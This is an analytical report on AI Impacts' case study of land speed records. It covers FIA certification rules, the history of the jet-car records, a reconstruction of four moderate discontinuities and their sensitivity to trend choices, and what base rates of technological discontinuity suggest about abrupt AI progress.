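# Land speed records in AI Impacts' study of discontinuous technological progress

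## What AI Impacts studied, and how the land speed record is set

The land speed record is the highest speed a person has reached on land in a vehicle. It stood at 39 mph in 1898 and has stood at 763 mph since 1997. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* is a short case study of whether the record ever jumped far ahead of its trend. No record came more than ten years ahead of the trend if all the records since 1898 form one straight line (the single-line reading), but four did, by 12, 13, 25 and 13 years, if the records form several straight lines, each with its own starting year (the split-trend reading).

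AI Impacts published its study of land speed records on 17 July 2019 and last updated it on 23 April 2020. The group wanted to know how often technologies of any kind leap ahead of their trends, because it hoped to judge whether artificial intelligence would.

### The project behind the study

Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, founded AI Impacts, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. AI Impacts began its search for abrupt technological progress in 2015. Its primary authors, Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo, explain why in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). They argue that if advanced AI arrives in one large jump, it is more likely to shift power, come sooner than forecasters expect and be dangerous.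 Research on how to prepare, or how to get some warning, would then matter more than research on when present trends will reach human-level ability. People who think about AI also disagreed about how likely a jump was, which suggested that evidence could help settle the question.

Old speed records can help forecast whether AI progress will jump because they contribute to a base rate, which is how often something happens in a comparison class, used as a starting estimate for a new case. If jumps are rare across ships, bridges, explosives and cars, a forecaster should start out doubtful that AI progress will jump, then adjust for whatever is particular to AI. The researchers also hoped to learn whether anything about a technology predicts a jump.

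AI Impacts gathered about ninety suggestions of possible jumps in technological progress. Its search, described in *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, included asking questions on Facebook and Quora and looking through Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. Discover reported that the group also offered bounties of $50 to $500 for strong examples. AI Impacts dropped many suggestions for lack of data and ended up with 38 trends, including the land speed record. Because the researchers went looking for jumps, they treat their collection as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar technologies.

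### What counts as a discontinuity

The project's word for a jump is a discontinuity: progress on some measure that arrives well before an extrapolation of the past trend would put it. The researchers give its size in years. They take the gain over the previous best, work out how long the old trend would have needed to produce that gain, and subtract the time that actually went by:

size in years = (new value − last value) ÷ rate of past progress − years since the last value

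The rate of past progress is the average yearly gain between the first point of the chosen trend and the last point before the new record. AI Impacts illustrates the calculation with an invented example. A measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. A new development now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

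Measuring discontinuities in years of progress makes their size depend on the earlier trend. A gain of 50 mph equals five years of progress if the record had been rising by 10 mph a year, and 25 years if it had been rising by 2 mph a year. The stretch of history chosen as the trend therefore greatly affects the result, which is how the same land speed records can yield either no discontinuities or four. The measure also subtracts the progress expected since the last record, so a technology that makes no progress for a century and then makes all the expected progress at once has a discontinuity of zero. The land speed record has more than once gone well over a decade without being broken, so some of its biggest gains in mph are smaller in years than they look.

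The project grades discontinuities as follows:

- moderate: 10 to 100 years of past progress at once
- large: 100 years or more
- substantial: any discontinuity of ten years or more, so both of the above

So the invented example is a moderate discontinuity, five years short of being large. All four land speed jumps are also moderate, near the bottom of the range.

A researcher also reviewed each discontinuity and labelled it "robust" if they judged it a clear departure from a well-established trend. This label does not depend on the discontinuity's size. Where the earlier data are sparse or fit no line well, a new point can be decades ahead of the best guess without surprising anyone. AI Impacts acknowledges that the label is a matter of judgement.

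### How a driver sets the record

The Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA), which governs motor sport worldwide, certifies land speed records. Its *2026 Appendix D Regulations for Land Speed Record Attempts* (2026) sets out the current requirements. The car takes a flying start, so it is already at speed when it enters the measured kilometre or mile. It must then cover the same distance in the opposite direction, which cancels out most of the help from the wind. The driver has 60 minutes from entering the measured distance on the first run to leaving it on the return.

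In September 1997 the British driver Andy Green twice beat the existing record speed in the jet car ThrustSSC, but neither run counted as a new record because technical problems prevented a return run within the required hour, according to Motor Sport's *Record team head for supersonic target*.

Officials average the two times, not the two speeds. When Green did complete both runs, on 25 September 1997, Motor Sport gave his speeds over the mile as 700.661 and 728.008 mph, which correspond to 5.138 and 4.945 seconds. The mean is 5.0415 seconds. The FIA keeps three decimal places without rounding, which gives 5.041 seconds, or 714.144 mph, matching the official figure. Averaging the two speeds would have given a result about 0.2 mph higher.

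The land speed record is an unusually clean measure of technical progress, at least in its later decades, because speeds are measured so precisely. The FIA requires automatic timing to a thousandth of a second and a straight course surveyed to one part in 10,000. At 763 mph, a car crosses the mile in 4.7 seconds, so a timing error of a thousandth of a second would change its measured speed by less than 0.2 mph, while the jumps at issue run to tens of mph.

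A new record must also beat the old one by at least one percent. Motor Sport's *Veteran Edwardian Vintage, December 1983* (1983) describes how this rule affected Richard Noble, who had just driven the jet car Thrust2 over the mile at 633.468 mph, more than one percent above the previous mile record. Over the kilometre he reached 634.050 mph, which beat the American Gary Gabelich's 630.388 mph but fell short of the 636.7 mph or so that he needed, so Gabelich kept the kilometre record. The public took little notice, because the mile is the recognised distance for the outright record, as Bloodhound Education's *Land Speed Record* explains.

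Speeds measured outside this procedure do not count. Stan Barrett's Budweiser Rocket Car allegedly reached 739.666 mph in California in 1979, but nobody had calibrated or certified the radar that measured it, according to Guinness World Records' *Land speed (fastest car)*. If officials had accepted the speed, Noble's run in 1983 and Green's first record in 1997 would not have been records, and the trend would have a different shape.

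### From electric carriages to jets

Gaston de Chasseloup-Laubat set the first record in the series on 18 December 1898, driving an electric car at 39.24 mph over a kilometre at Achères, near Paris. He and the Belgian Camille Jenatzy then traded the record until Jenatzy reached 65.79 mph in April 1899. A steam car took the record in 1902, and a petrol car beat it within four months. A steam car took the record once more in 1906, when Fred Marriott reached 127.66 mph at Daytona Beach.

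After the First World War, builders put aircraft engines into cars, and later two or three engines into one car. Henry Segrave passed 200 mph in 1927 in a car with two. Malcolm Campbell passed 300 mph in 1935 at the Bonneville Salt Flats in Utah, where most later records were also set. John Cobb was the last of these piston-engined record holders. His Railton Mobil Special averaged 394 mph in September 1947, a record that stood for almost sixteen years.

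All these cars were wheel-driven, meaning that the engine sent its power to the wheels. Spirit of America, built by the American Craig Breedlove, was pushed along by the thrust of a jet engine, and its wheels only rolled. Breedlove had fitted a turbojet from an F-86 fighter to a narrow three-wheeled body, and on 5 August 1963 he averaged 407 mph at Bonneville.

The FIA would not recognise the run because its regulations required four wheels and drive through the wheels. It had earlier excluded vehicles with propeller or rocket propulsion (FIA, 1950). Accounts differ on which objection mattered more in 1963; according to one, the number of wheels was the only objection anyone seriously raised at the time. The motorcyclists' federation, the Fédération Internationale de Motocyclisme (FIM), allowed three wheels and accepted the record. In July 1964 Donald Campbell, Malcolm's son, drove Bluebird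 CN7 at 403 mph on Lake Eyre in Australia. He was disappointed, but he became the official FIA record holder because Bluebird's gas turbine drove its wheels. His speed was about 4 mph below Breedlove's.

Between October 2 and 27, 1964, Tom Green, Art Arfons and Breedlove set five records in jet cars at Bonneville, raising the mark from 407 to 537 mph. Breedlove added 58 mph to his own record in two days. At the end of the later attempt, he lost his braking parachutes, skidded for miles and ended up in a brine pond. The new four-wheeled jet cars qualified with neither federation, because they were not motorcycles and their engines did not drive their wheels.

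On 11 December 1964 the FIA and the FIM met in Paris and agreed on a single absolute record, which would be the highest speed either body had recorded for any vehicle running on wheels, whether or not the wheels were driven. A separate FIA class for cars not driven through their wheels seems to have come later, since the FIA's yearbook (1970) dates the decision to recognise "Special Vehicles" to about two years earlier.

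The dispute affects any trend line drawn through the records. Under the FIA's 1963 rules, the record stayed at Cobb's 394 mph until Campbell's run, and the jet runs of October 1964 don't count. Under the Paris rule, Campbell never held the absolute record. AI Impacts counts the jets from 1963 onwards, which follows the speeds people actually reached and seems the sensible choice for a study of technology.

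Breedlove and Arfons traded the record three more times in November 1965, raising it to 601 mph. Gabelich took it to 622 mph in 1970 in the Blue Flame, a rocket car, and Noble added 11 mph in 1983. On 25 September 1997, Green raised it by almost 81 mph, which Motor Sport noted was the largest single increase in the record's history. On 15 October, he drove ThrustSSC through the sound barrier at 763.035 mph.

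| Date | Driver and car | Propulsion | Kilometre (mph) | Mile (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 Sep 1947 | Cobb, Railton Mobil Special | piston engines, wheel-driven | 394.2 | 394.2 |
| 5 Aug 1963 | Breedlove, Spirit of America | jet | – | 407.4 |
| 17 Jul 1964 | Campbell, Bluebird CN7 | gas turbine, wheel-driven | – | 403.1 |
| 2 Oct 1964 | Tom Green, Wingfoot Express | jet | – | 413.2 |
| 5 Oct 1964 | Arfons, Green Monster | jet | – | 434.0 |
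| 13 Oct 1964 | Breedlove, Spirit of America | jet | – | 468.7 |
| 15 Oct 1964 | Breedlove, Spirit of America | jet | – | 526.3 |
| 27 Oct 1964 | Arfons, Green Monster | jet | – | 536.7 |
| 2 Nov 1965 | Breedlove, Sonic 1 | jet | 555.5 | 555.5 |
| 7 Nov 1965 | Arfons, Green Monster | jet | 576.6 | 576.6 |
| 15 Nov 1965 | Breedlove, Sonic 1 | jet | 594.0 | 600.6 |
| 23 Oct 1970 | Gabelich, Blue Flame | rocket | 630.4 | 622.4 |
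| 4 Oct 1983 | Noble, Thrust2 | jet | 634.1 | 633.5 |
| 25 Sep 1997 | Andy Green, ThrustSSC | jet | 714.0 | 714.1 |
| 15 Oct 1997 | Andy Green, ThrustSSC | jet | 760.3 | 763.0 |

ThrustSSC's record still stands in late 2026, so the study's series of records is still current. Green set another world record in August 2026, at 406 mph, but only for cars with hydrogen combustion engines. ABC News' *Britain's Andy Green sets another speed record* (2026) distinguishes this from the overall record and reports that nobody has come close to his 1997 speed.

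### Where the study's figures come from

In May 2019, AI Impacts copied its speeds from Wikipedia's list of land speed records, and it states that it did not verify them. It expects many minor errors in the project as a whole, based on how often its researchers had already found and corrected errors.

Where a record has both a kilometre speed and a mile speed, the study uses their average, a figure that no official body certified. ThrustSSC's final record is then about 761.7 mph and Blue Flame's about 626.4 mph. The choice of measure usually makes little difference, but Noble's 1983 gain over Gabelich is 11 mph on the mile, under 4 mph on the kilometre and about 7 mph on the average.

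The early records are less reliable than the later ones. Before 1924, several national clubs certified speeds by different standards and did not always accept one another's records. The first record to average two runs in opposite directions was set in 1914, at 124 mph, which was slower than Marriott's steam car had gone eight years earlier. The FIA's predecessor added two-way runs and wheel drive to its regulations in 1924. An error of a few mph in 1905 would have little effect on a trend line that runs to 1997, and none on a trend that starts decades later.

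## How the jumps were measured, record by record

AI Impacts measured each jump by dividing the gain over the previous record by the rate of past progress, then subtracting the years between the two records. The speeds and dates come from the list of records, but estimating the rate requires a researcher to judge where the trend begins.

### How AI Impacts draws a trend

The rate is calculated from only the first and last points of a trend, so the records in between don't affect it, although they would affect the slope of a fitted line.

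The method of calculating a trend's rate matters most when the trend contains few records. On a trend that starts in November 1965, only three records came before Andy Green's first, in September 1997: 597.3 mph in 1965, 626.4 mph in 1970 and 633.8 mph in 1983. (These speeds, like all those used below, are averages of the speeds over the kilometre and the mile where a record has both.) A line from the first of these three records to the last rises by 2.04 mph a year, which makes Green's jump 25 years. A least-squares line through all three rises by only 1.74 mph a year, which would make the jump 32 years.

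AI Impacts considers the two-point rate a reasonable estimate of expected yearly progress because a researcher has already chosen a period that the rate fits. The argument is weaker here than it would be for a long, steady trend. The record rose by 5.9 mph a year between 1965 and 1970 and by less than 0.6 mph a year between 1970 and 1983, so neither rate describes the whole period well.

A trend's starting point stays fixed while its end point moves forward with each new record. A jump therefore raises the rate used to measure the next jump, which then equals fewer years of progress.

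AI Impacts expects trends to be linear or exponential. It leans towards exponential in unclear cases, but generally treats a curve as linear if it does not bend upwards. The land speed record does not bend upwards over its whole history. It rose by about 8.1 mph a year from 1898 to August 1939 and by about 6.8 mph a year from then until October 1997. A straight line is therefore the natural choice, and an exponential trend would only reduce the largest jump from 25 years to 22.

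Researchers also decide when an old trend has ended. If progress seems to have become faster, AI Impacts generally starts a new trend at the third point. After a single jump, it still expects future progress at close to the old rate. After two jumps in a row, it expects the faster pace to continue and measures the next record against that. It has no matching rule for slowdowns, so the researcher judges when one has begun.

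### The four jumps

The four records that AI Impacts identifies as jumps are the third and fourth jet records, which Art Arfons and Craig Breedlove set in October 1964, and the last two records in the series, which Green set in 1997. The trends' starting years are in a separate spreadsheet, not on the study's page, so this report reconstructs the calculation from the published list of records. The reconstruction reproduces the sizes of all four jumps if one trend starts with John Cobb's 368.8 mph in August 1939 and another with Breedlove's 597.3 mph in November 1965.

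| New record | Trend starts | Previous record (mph) | Gain (mph) | Rate (mph a year) | Gain ÷ rate (years) | Years elapsed | Size (years) | Published size (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arfons, 434.0 mph, 5 Oct 1964 | Aug 1939 | 413.2 | 20.8 | 1.77 | 11.8 | 0.01 | 11.8 | 12 |
| Breedlove, 468.7 mph, 13 Oct 1964 | Aug 1939 | 434.0 | 34.7 | 2.60 | 13.4 | 0.02 | 13.3 | 13 |
| Green, 714.1 mph, 25 Sep 1997 | Nov 1965 | 633.8 | 80.3 | 2.04 | 39.4 | 13.98 | 25.4 | 25 |
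| Green, 761.7 mph, 15 Oct 1997 | Nov 1965 | 714.1 | 47.6 | 3.66 | 13.0 | 0.05 | 12.9 | 13 |

Between 23 August 1939 and 2 October 1964, the record rose from 368.8 to 413.2 mph, which is 44.4 mph in 25.1 years, or 1.77 mph a year. Three days later, Arfons raised it by another 20.8 mph, equal to nearly twelve years of progress at that rate. Subtracting the three days that had passed barely changes the size of the jump.

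The two starting dates are inferred but well supported. No other starting record in the list gives Arfons a jump of 12 years, and only November 1965 gives Green one of 25 years. AI Impacts also reports a rate of 1.8 mph a year just before the fast progress of October 1964, which matches the 1.77 mph a year in the table. Starting the trend at Cobb's next record, in 1947, would give only 1.1 mph a year, and starting it at George Eyston's 357.5 mph in September 1938 would give 2.1 mph a year.

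A researcher could also plausibly see a slowdown starting in August 1939. The record had risen by about 14 mph a year since February 1931. It then stood through the Second World War until 1947, when Cobb raised it by 25 mph, and nobody beat him until 1963. It is harder to infer how the study divided the years before 1939, because it reports no jump in those years that could be matched to a starting date.

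Averaging the kilometre and mile speeds also affects the results. Green's September jump is 25 years with the averages used in the published results, but would be 30 with mile speeds alone and 22 with kilometre speeds alone. His October jump is 13 years with the averages, but would be 14 with mile speeds and 12 with kilometre speeds. The choice barely affects the two 1964 jumps, because the list gives only mile speeds for October 1964.

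AI Impacts attributes the four jumps to "different turbojet-powered vehicles", but there were only three cars, because Green drove ThrustSSC for the last two jumps. A count of the inventions that produced a jump would therefore include ThrustSSC only once. ThrustSSC's engines were turbofans, a type of jet engine in which some of the air bypasses the core.

Green's October jump is half the size of his September one largely because his September record of 714.1 mph had already raised the trend from 2.04 to 3.66 mph a year. At the older rate, October's further gain of 47.6 mph would have been 23 years ahead of trend instead of 13. If Green had set no record in September and gone straight to 761.7 mph in the same car in October, the formula would give one jump of about 49 years.

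### The record that the third-point rule removes

On 15 October 1964, two days after his own jump of 13 years, Breedlove added another 57.6 mph and reached 526.3 mph. This was the biggest gain of the decade, yet it is not among the four jumps. Measured on the trend from August 1939, it would have been:

57.6 ÷ 3.97 − 0.01 = 14.5 years

The third record in the burst was a bigger advance than either of the two jumps before it. The study probably left it out because of the rule about the third point. Arfons and Breedlove had just produced two jumps in a row, so the third record belongs to a new and much faster trend.

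The rate AI Impacts gives for 1964–65 fits a trend starting on 2 October 1964, with Tom Green's 413.2 mph. In the eleven days to 13 October, the record rose by 55.5 mph, or just over 5 mph a day. At that rate, the next 57.6 mph would have taken a little more than eleven days, but it took two. The resulting record was therefore about nine days early on this trend, compared with 14.5 years early on the old one.

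The rule is sensible in principle, since a forecaster who has just watched two large jumps should expect more. But a trend based on three runs in eleven days is an extreme case. Nobody could reasonably have expected the record to keep rising by 5 mph a day, and Arfons's next record, twelve days later, added only about 10 mph.

None of the other records after August 1939 comes close to the ten-year threshold in this reconstruction. Breedlove's first jet record, in 1963, was almost 12 years behind the trend from 1939. Tom Green's record was about two years ahead of that trend. Gary Gabelich's rocket car was nearly five years behind the very fast trend of 1964–65, and Richard Noble's Thrust2 was almost 12 years behind the trend that starts in November 1965.

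### One line from 1898

When the records are treated as a single trend line, every rate starts from Gaston de Chasseloup-Laubat's 39.24 mph in December 1898. AI Impacts reports only that no jump exceeded ten years, and recalculating the jumps record by record gives the same result. The table below lists the records with the largest positive jumps, along with two that fell behind the line.

| New record | Gain (mph) | Rate since 1898 (mph a year) | Gain ÷ rate (years) | Years elapsed | Size (years) |
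|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segrave, 203.8 mph, 29 Mar 1927 | 28.9 | 4.82 | 6.0 | 0.1 | 5.9 |
| Breedlove, 407.4 mph, 5 Aug 1963 | 13.3 | 7.28 | 1.8 | 15.9 | −14.1 |
| Breedlove, 468.7 mph, 13 Oct 1964 | 34.7 | 6.00 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 5.8 |
| Breedlove, 526.3 mph, 15 Oct 1964 | 57.6 | 6.53 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 8.8 |
| Green, 714.1 mph, 25 Sep 1997 | 80.3 | 7.01 | 11.5 | 14.0 | −2.5 |
| Green, 761.7 mph, 15 Oct 1997 | 47.6 | 6.83 | 7.0 | 0.1 | 6.9 |

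Measured against a single trend from 1898, the largest jump is Breedlove's run on 15 October 1964, at 8.8 years. It was less than 8 mph short of the roughly 534 mph needed for a ten-year jump. This run does not appear in the split-trend results. Arfons's jump is 12 years on the split trends but only 3.7 years on the single trend, because the record had risen by 5.68 mph a year since 1898 and by only 1.77 mph a year since 1939.

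The result also depends on how the drivers divided up their progress, because each new record became the baseline for the next. Between 2 and 15 October 1964, rival drivers raised the record by 113 mph in three steps, which were 3.7, 5.8 and 8.8 years ahead of the line. If one car had raised the record directly from 413.2 to 526.3 mph on 15 October, the jump would have been almost 20 years ahead, and the single-line reading would contain a discontinuity.

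### What subtracting the waiting time does

Green's record of September 1997 added 80.3 mph, more than any other record in the series, but it came later than the single trend line predicted. The gain equalled 11.5 years of progress at the rate since 1898, and 14 years had passed since Noble's record. Extending the line from 1983 gives about 732 mph for September 1997, compared with the 714.1 mph Green reached.

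On the trend from November 1965, the same gain equaled 39.4 years of progress, because progress had been much slower since then. Subtracting the same 14-year wait leaves 25.4 years. The wait cancels about a third of the gain in this reading, compared with all of it in the other.

Breedlove's 407.4 mph in 1963 is the clearest case of a new technology arriving without a jump. It was the first record set with jet propulsion, but it beat Cobb's record from almost sixteen years earlier by only 13.3 mph. At the rate of the trend from 1939, that gain would have taken about four years, so the record came nearly 12 years later than the trend predicted.

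The subtraction suits forecasting, but the formula gives the same result whether engineers spent a decade trying and failing or hardly anybody tried.

ThrustSSC's record has stood for 29 years, and the speed needed for another discontinuity has risen every year. From November 1965 to October 1997, the record rose from 597.3 to 761.7 mph, a trend of 5.15 mph a year. To be ten years ahead of that trend, a record set at the end of 2026 would need 39.2 years of progress, which is the 29.2 years since October 1997 plus ten more. That is a gain of about 202 mph, to a little over 963 mph. A car that reached 900 mph would beat ThrustSSC's record by almost 140 mph but still be behind the trend, which has risen to about 912 mph.

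The threshold could be higher still. ThrustSSC produced two jumps in a row, so a researcher could start a new trend for the next record, the third point, as the study seems to have done for 1964. If that trend began with Noble's record of 1983, the last one before the two jumps, the rate would be 9.1 mph a year and the threshold about 1,119 mph. The builders of the British car Bloodhound have aimed for 1,050 mph. At the end of 2026, that speed would be about 27 years ahead of the trend from 1965 but only about two years ahead of the trend from 1983.

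## Whether the jumps count as discontinuities

All four jumps pass the ten-year threshold on the split trends, but Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, lists maximum land speed among the areas where AI Impacts found no robust discontinuity. She says the rate of progress changed suddenly and enormously, but the new records came so close together that none was far from the average progress between the first record and the latest. A forecaster who is quicker to expect short-term trends to continue will find several moderate discontinuities, and Grace thinks that expectation is arguably reasonable when the trends are as well defined as these. Either way, she considers the changes in rate "the more basic thing going on".

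Her first point fits 1964 well. From 1898 to 1947 the record rose by about 7.3 mph a year, and extending that trend to October 1964 gives about 518 mph. (This figure and the recalculated sizes below come from applying AI Impacts' method to the list of records, and AI Impacts has not published them.) On 2 October 1964 the record was 413 mph, some 14 years behind the trend. By 27 October it was 537 mph, about two and a half years ahead. Most of that month's increase therefore closed a gap that had developed since 1947.

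Andy Green's record of September 1997 needs a different explanation, because it came 14 years after the previous one. The earlier trend was unclear. Someone forecasting in 1983 could have expected about 642 mph by September 1997 from the pace since 1970, 662 mph from the pace since 1965, or 732 mph from the pace since 1898. Green's 714 mph lies inside that range. Grace notes that when a trend is very ambiguous, a jump has to be larger to fall clearly outside it. By that standard, a jump of 25 years' progress, measured against only three earlier records, is not large enough.

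### The jumps and the project's totals

The four jumps also seem to be missing from the project's overall count. AI Impacts reports 88 substantial discontinuities in 20 of its 38 trends. The summary spreadsheet behind those totals lists 88 discontinuities across 20 trends, and none is a land speed record. The totals therefore appear to follow the single-line reading, in which land speed is one of the 18 trends without a discontinuity, though AI Impacts does not state this.

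Neither size nor lack of robustness explains the omission. The rows contain many discontinuities that Grace did not judge robust, including one of just ten years for the steamship Oregon's record Atlantic crossing in 1884. Timing doesn't explain it either, since the project page that gives the totals also reports the four land speed jumps in its summary of the case.

Adding the jumps would change little. The number of discontinuities would rise from 88 to 92, the share of trends with a discontinuity from 53% to 55%, and the average number per trend from 2.3 to 2.4. The project's counts of robust discontinuities and of large ones would stay the same.

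### How far the sizes depend on choices

Small changes to the starting dates or the data move the jumps a long way:

| Changed choice | New record | Published size (years) | Recalculated size (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later trend starts in October 1970, not November 1965 | Green, Sep 1997 | 25 | 128 |
| The same, with mile speeds only | Green, Sep 1997 | 25 | 80 |
| The same, with kilometre speeds only | Green, Sep 1997 | 25 | 276 |
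| Craig Breedlove's kilometre speed in November 1965 is 600.8 mph, not 594 | Green, Sep 1997 | 25 | 29 |
| Earlier trend starts in September 1938, not August 1939 | Art Arfons, 5 Oct 1964 | 12 | 9.7 |
| Earlier trend starts in September 1947, not August 1939 | Art Arfons, 5 Oct 1964 | 12 | 19 |

Starting the trend in 1970 gives the most dramatic result, because it turns a moderate discontinuity into a large one. A researcher could defend that date, since progress slowed sharply after Gary Gabelich's record that year. But the trend would then consist of two records, the fewest that AI Impacts accepts, and its slope would depend entirely on Richard Noble's margin over Gabelich, which was 11 mph over the mile and less than 4 mph over the kilometre. Dividing Green's gain of 80 mph by such a small slope produces a huge number of years, and changing Noble's margin by a few mph would change the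 result by decades. The figure of 128 years is therefore better evidence that the trend has too few records to be usable than that ThrustSSC was more than a century early.

If the earlier trend starts with George Eyston's record of September 1938, less than a year before the start date that fits the study's results, Arfons's jump falls just below the ten years needed to count as a discontinuity. Breedlove's jump eight days later still counts with this earlier start, at just under 12 years.

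The lists of records also differ. Dry Lakes Racers Australia's *Land Speed Records 1898-2002* gives Breedlove's kilometre speed on 15 November 1965 as 600.842 mph. Wikipedia's list, from which AI Impacts took its data, gives 594 mph, the only jet-age speed in that list without a decimal. His speed over the mile isn't in dispute. HISTORY.com's *Craig Breedlove sets new land-speed record* (2009) reports runs of 593.178 and 608.201 mph, which average to the official 600.601 mph.

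A higher kilometre speed in 1965 would add four years to Green's jump because it would flatten the trend that follows. The FIA lists only the mile speed among Breedlove's achievements, so it doesn't show which kilometre speed is right. The Australian list isn't clearly better than Wikipedia's, since it is marked as a work in progress. It also has kilometre speeds for the first two records of October 1964, which Wikipedia's list lacks, and averaging these in would shrink Arfons's jump from 12 years to 11.

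None of these corrections would make a jump robust, but they show that the published jump sizes are far less certain than the speeds.

### Why closely spaced records hide a burst

Because AI Impacts measures one record at a time, a burst of progress counts as a discontinuity only if one of its steps is big enough. Suppose somebody had broken the record by the same amount every day from October 1964 to November 1965. The record would have risen by 184 mph in thirteen months, about a century of progress at the old rate of 1.8 mph a year. But each daily gain would have been less than half a mile per hour, or about a quarter of a year of progress, so none would have counted as a discontinuity.

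The five records of October 1964 partly resemble this imaginary case. If a researcher keeps only the best speed of each calendar year, the five become a single jump from 407 to 537 mph. That jump is about 21 years ahead of trend even on the single line from 1898, and about 79 years ahead on the trend from 1939. ThrustSSC's two records merge in the same way, but their combined jump is only about four years on the single line.

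The project has a precedent for using yearly figures. In its study of the greatest altitudes that human-made objects have reached, AI Impacts measured altitude roughly once a year, a choice Grace calls somewhat arbitrary. The timing mattered because some pellets that researchers shot into space in 1957 never came down, so their altitude kept rising and the size of the jump depended on when one measured it. She notes that, strictly speaking, every increase in altitude is continuous, and that the project is really looking for jumps in the height reached within some period.

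The same is true of speed records, except that drivers, not researchers, chose the intervals. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Arfons beat Breedlove's first record of 1965 within a week, and Breedlove took the record back a few days later. If only one team had been competing, the same technology might have produced fewer and larger steps. The number and size of the discontinuities on this measure therefore depend partly on how many people were competing.

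Using every record still makes sense because it keeps all the information, and a forecaster who followed the news from Bonneville could have revised their expectations within days. Yearly figures suit the different question of how far the record could move between one check and the next.

### A change of rate, or a jump

AI Impacts' strongest evidence for a rate change is the contrast around October 1964. It calculates that the record had been rising by 1.8 mph a year just before the second jet car, and then rose about ninety times as fast, by 164 mph a year, through 1965.

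The higher figure is an average over thirteen months, but the record rose only near the start and end of that period. Drivers added 124 mph between 2 and 27 October 1964, nothing for the next year, and another 61 mph by mid-November 1965. After that the record rose by only about 2 mph a year until 1983, close to the pace before jet-powered cars.

On a graph of the whole century, this looks more like a step between two nearly flat stretches than a new rate of progress. Treated as a single event, the rise from 413 to 597 mph was about 103 years ahead of the trend from 1939, enough to count as a large discontinuity, and about 31 years ahead of the single line. Grace's description is right when the records are viewed day by day, but over decades the burst was a jump. The method has no rule for choosing between these scales.

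The first jet car produced no jump, which adds to the case for a rate change. AI Impacts points out that the car's August 1963 record doesn't seem to be part of the faster progress either. The next jet record came fourteen months later.

Grace's observation about other trends may explain why jets made so little difference at first. A new kind of machine may improve steadily for years without setting a record because it is still worse than the existing kind. If it improves faster, it eventually overtakes the existing kind, but at first it is only slightly better, so the record starts to rise faster without jumping. Grace suspects that something similar happened with rockets in land speed. Jets fit the account better, since they set all the records of the burst and the only rocket car to hold the record came five years later.

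High-temperature superconductors followed a similar course. The first of this new family, found in 1986, was not far above the existing trend in the temperature at which superconductors lose all electrical resistance. The second, found a year later, raised the record from about 35 to 93 kelvin, and Grace did judge that jump robust. She describes the superconductors as a striking case of a new technology bringing a new rate of progress more than a jump. Unlike theirs, the land speed record's new rate didn't last.

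### The aircraft that did count

The closest comparison in the project is the speed record for crewed aircraft. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds one discontinuity between 1903 and 1976. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British research jet, raised the record from 822 to 1,132 mph, 19 years ahead of the linear trend from 1903. Grace counts it as one of five events that produced moderate robust discontinuities but no large ones.

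The Fairey Delta 2's 19-year airspeed jump is smaller than the 25-year jump of ThrustSSC's first record, but its trend rests on about sixty earlier records, compared with three for ThrustSSC's. The airspeed result also leaves more room for error in the earlier rate of progress. That rate, about 16 mph a year, would have to nearly double before the jump fell below ten years. A rate 18% higher would bring Arfons's jump below ten years, and one 64% higher would do the same for ThrustSSC's. For both of these land speed jumps, the single-line rate is more than three times the split-trend rate.

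Faster progress also lasted longer in the air than on land. Airspeed records rose by an average of 129 mph a year from about the time of the aircraft's record until 1965, which was most of a decade, while the comparable period on land lasted thirteen months.

Even so, the contrast arises partly because the jet cars spread their 1964 gain over five records, while the Fairey Delta 2 made its gain in one. Measured against a single line based on more than forty earlier records, the cars' combined gain was about 21 years of progress, slightly more than the aircraft's by the same measure.

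## What the case says about the chance of abrupt AI progress

The land speed record is relevant to AI mainly as one of the 38 trends from which AI Impacts took its base rates, since a single trend cannot show how often technologies advance abruptly. The group found a substantial discontinuity in 20 of the trends (53%) and a large robust one in 12 (32%). On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance per year of a large robust discontinuity.

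The totals seem to leave out the four land speed jumps. Including them would barely raise the first figure and would not change the other two.

### Why the base rates are upper bounds

AI Impacts went looking for jumps, so a random sample of 38 trends would probably contain fewer. The researchers may also have missed some jumps because they studied some trends for only part of their history, but this error is smaller.

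The 32% and the 0.1% can also mislead a forecaster who applies them to the wrong question. The 32% is the chance of a jump somewhere in the period studied, which for some trends is thousands of years. The 0.1% implies only about a 2% chance over twenty years. Grace adds a third figure, which seems more useful for AI. In an average trend, about 14% of all progress came from large robust discontinuities, and she treats this as the chance that any given level of progress arrives in such a jump. This fits the question of whether AI will reach human level abruptly, because that question is about a level of progress rather than a year. The choice of trends still inflates the 14%.

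The rate of discontinuities also varies with what a trend measures. AI Impacts found discontinuities in 13 of 16 trends for product features, such as the size of ships, but in only 2 of 6 trends that roughly measure how well a product does its main job, such as how much cotton one person can clean in a day. None of those six had a large discontinuity. AI's overall ability seems closer to the second group, which is a reason for a lower starting estimate, but six trends is a very small sample.

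### A rival estimate

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors had probably not chosen them for abrupt progress. He judged each one mostly by reading its entry, and found a discontinuity in 19, a possible one in 13 and probably none in 18.

Sempere called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the 50 items on his list. He assumed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' tests for size and robustness, which left 4 in 50, and he rounded this to about 10%. He raised the estimate to about 30% for AI, perhaps because OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had been a discontinuity, but admitted that he had no principled basis for the adjustment. He warned that his interest in discontinuities might have led him to see too many.

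A researcher involved in AI Impacts' investigation replied that 4 in 50 might be too high. AI Impacts' 32% is the share of strong candidates that proved large and robust, whereas Sempere had roughly estimated how many technologies become strong candidates. The two investigations shared eight cases. Sempere had rated seven of them as plausibly big, and AI Impacts had found discontinuities in three, all large and robust. That is a higher success rate than the one-third Sempere assumed. But some of his categories, such as robotics, cover many technologies, and a category that broad will probably contain a jump even if jumps are rare.

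Sempere answered that eight cases are too few to distinguish between such rates. He also checked the point about breadth and found big discontinuities in 24% of his broad categories and 24% of his narrow ones.

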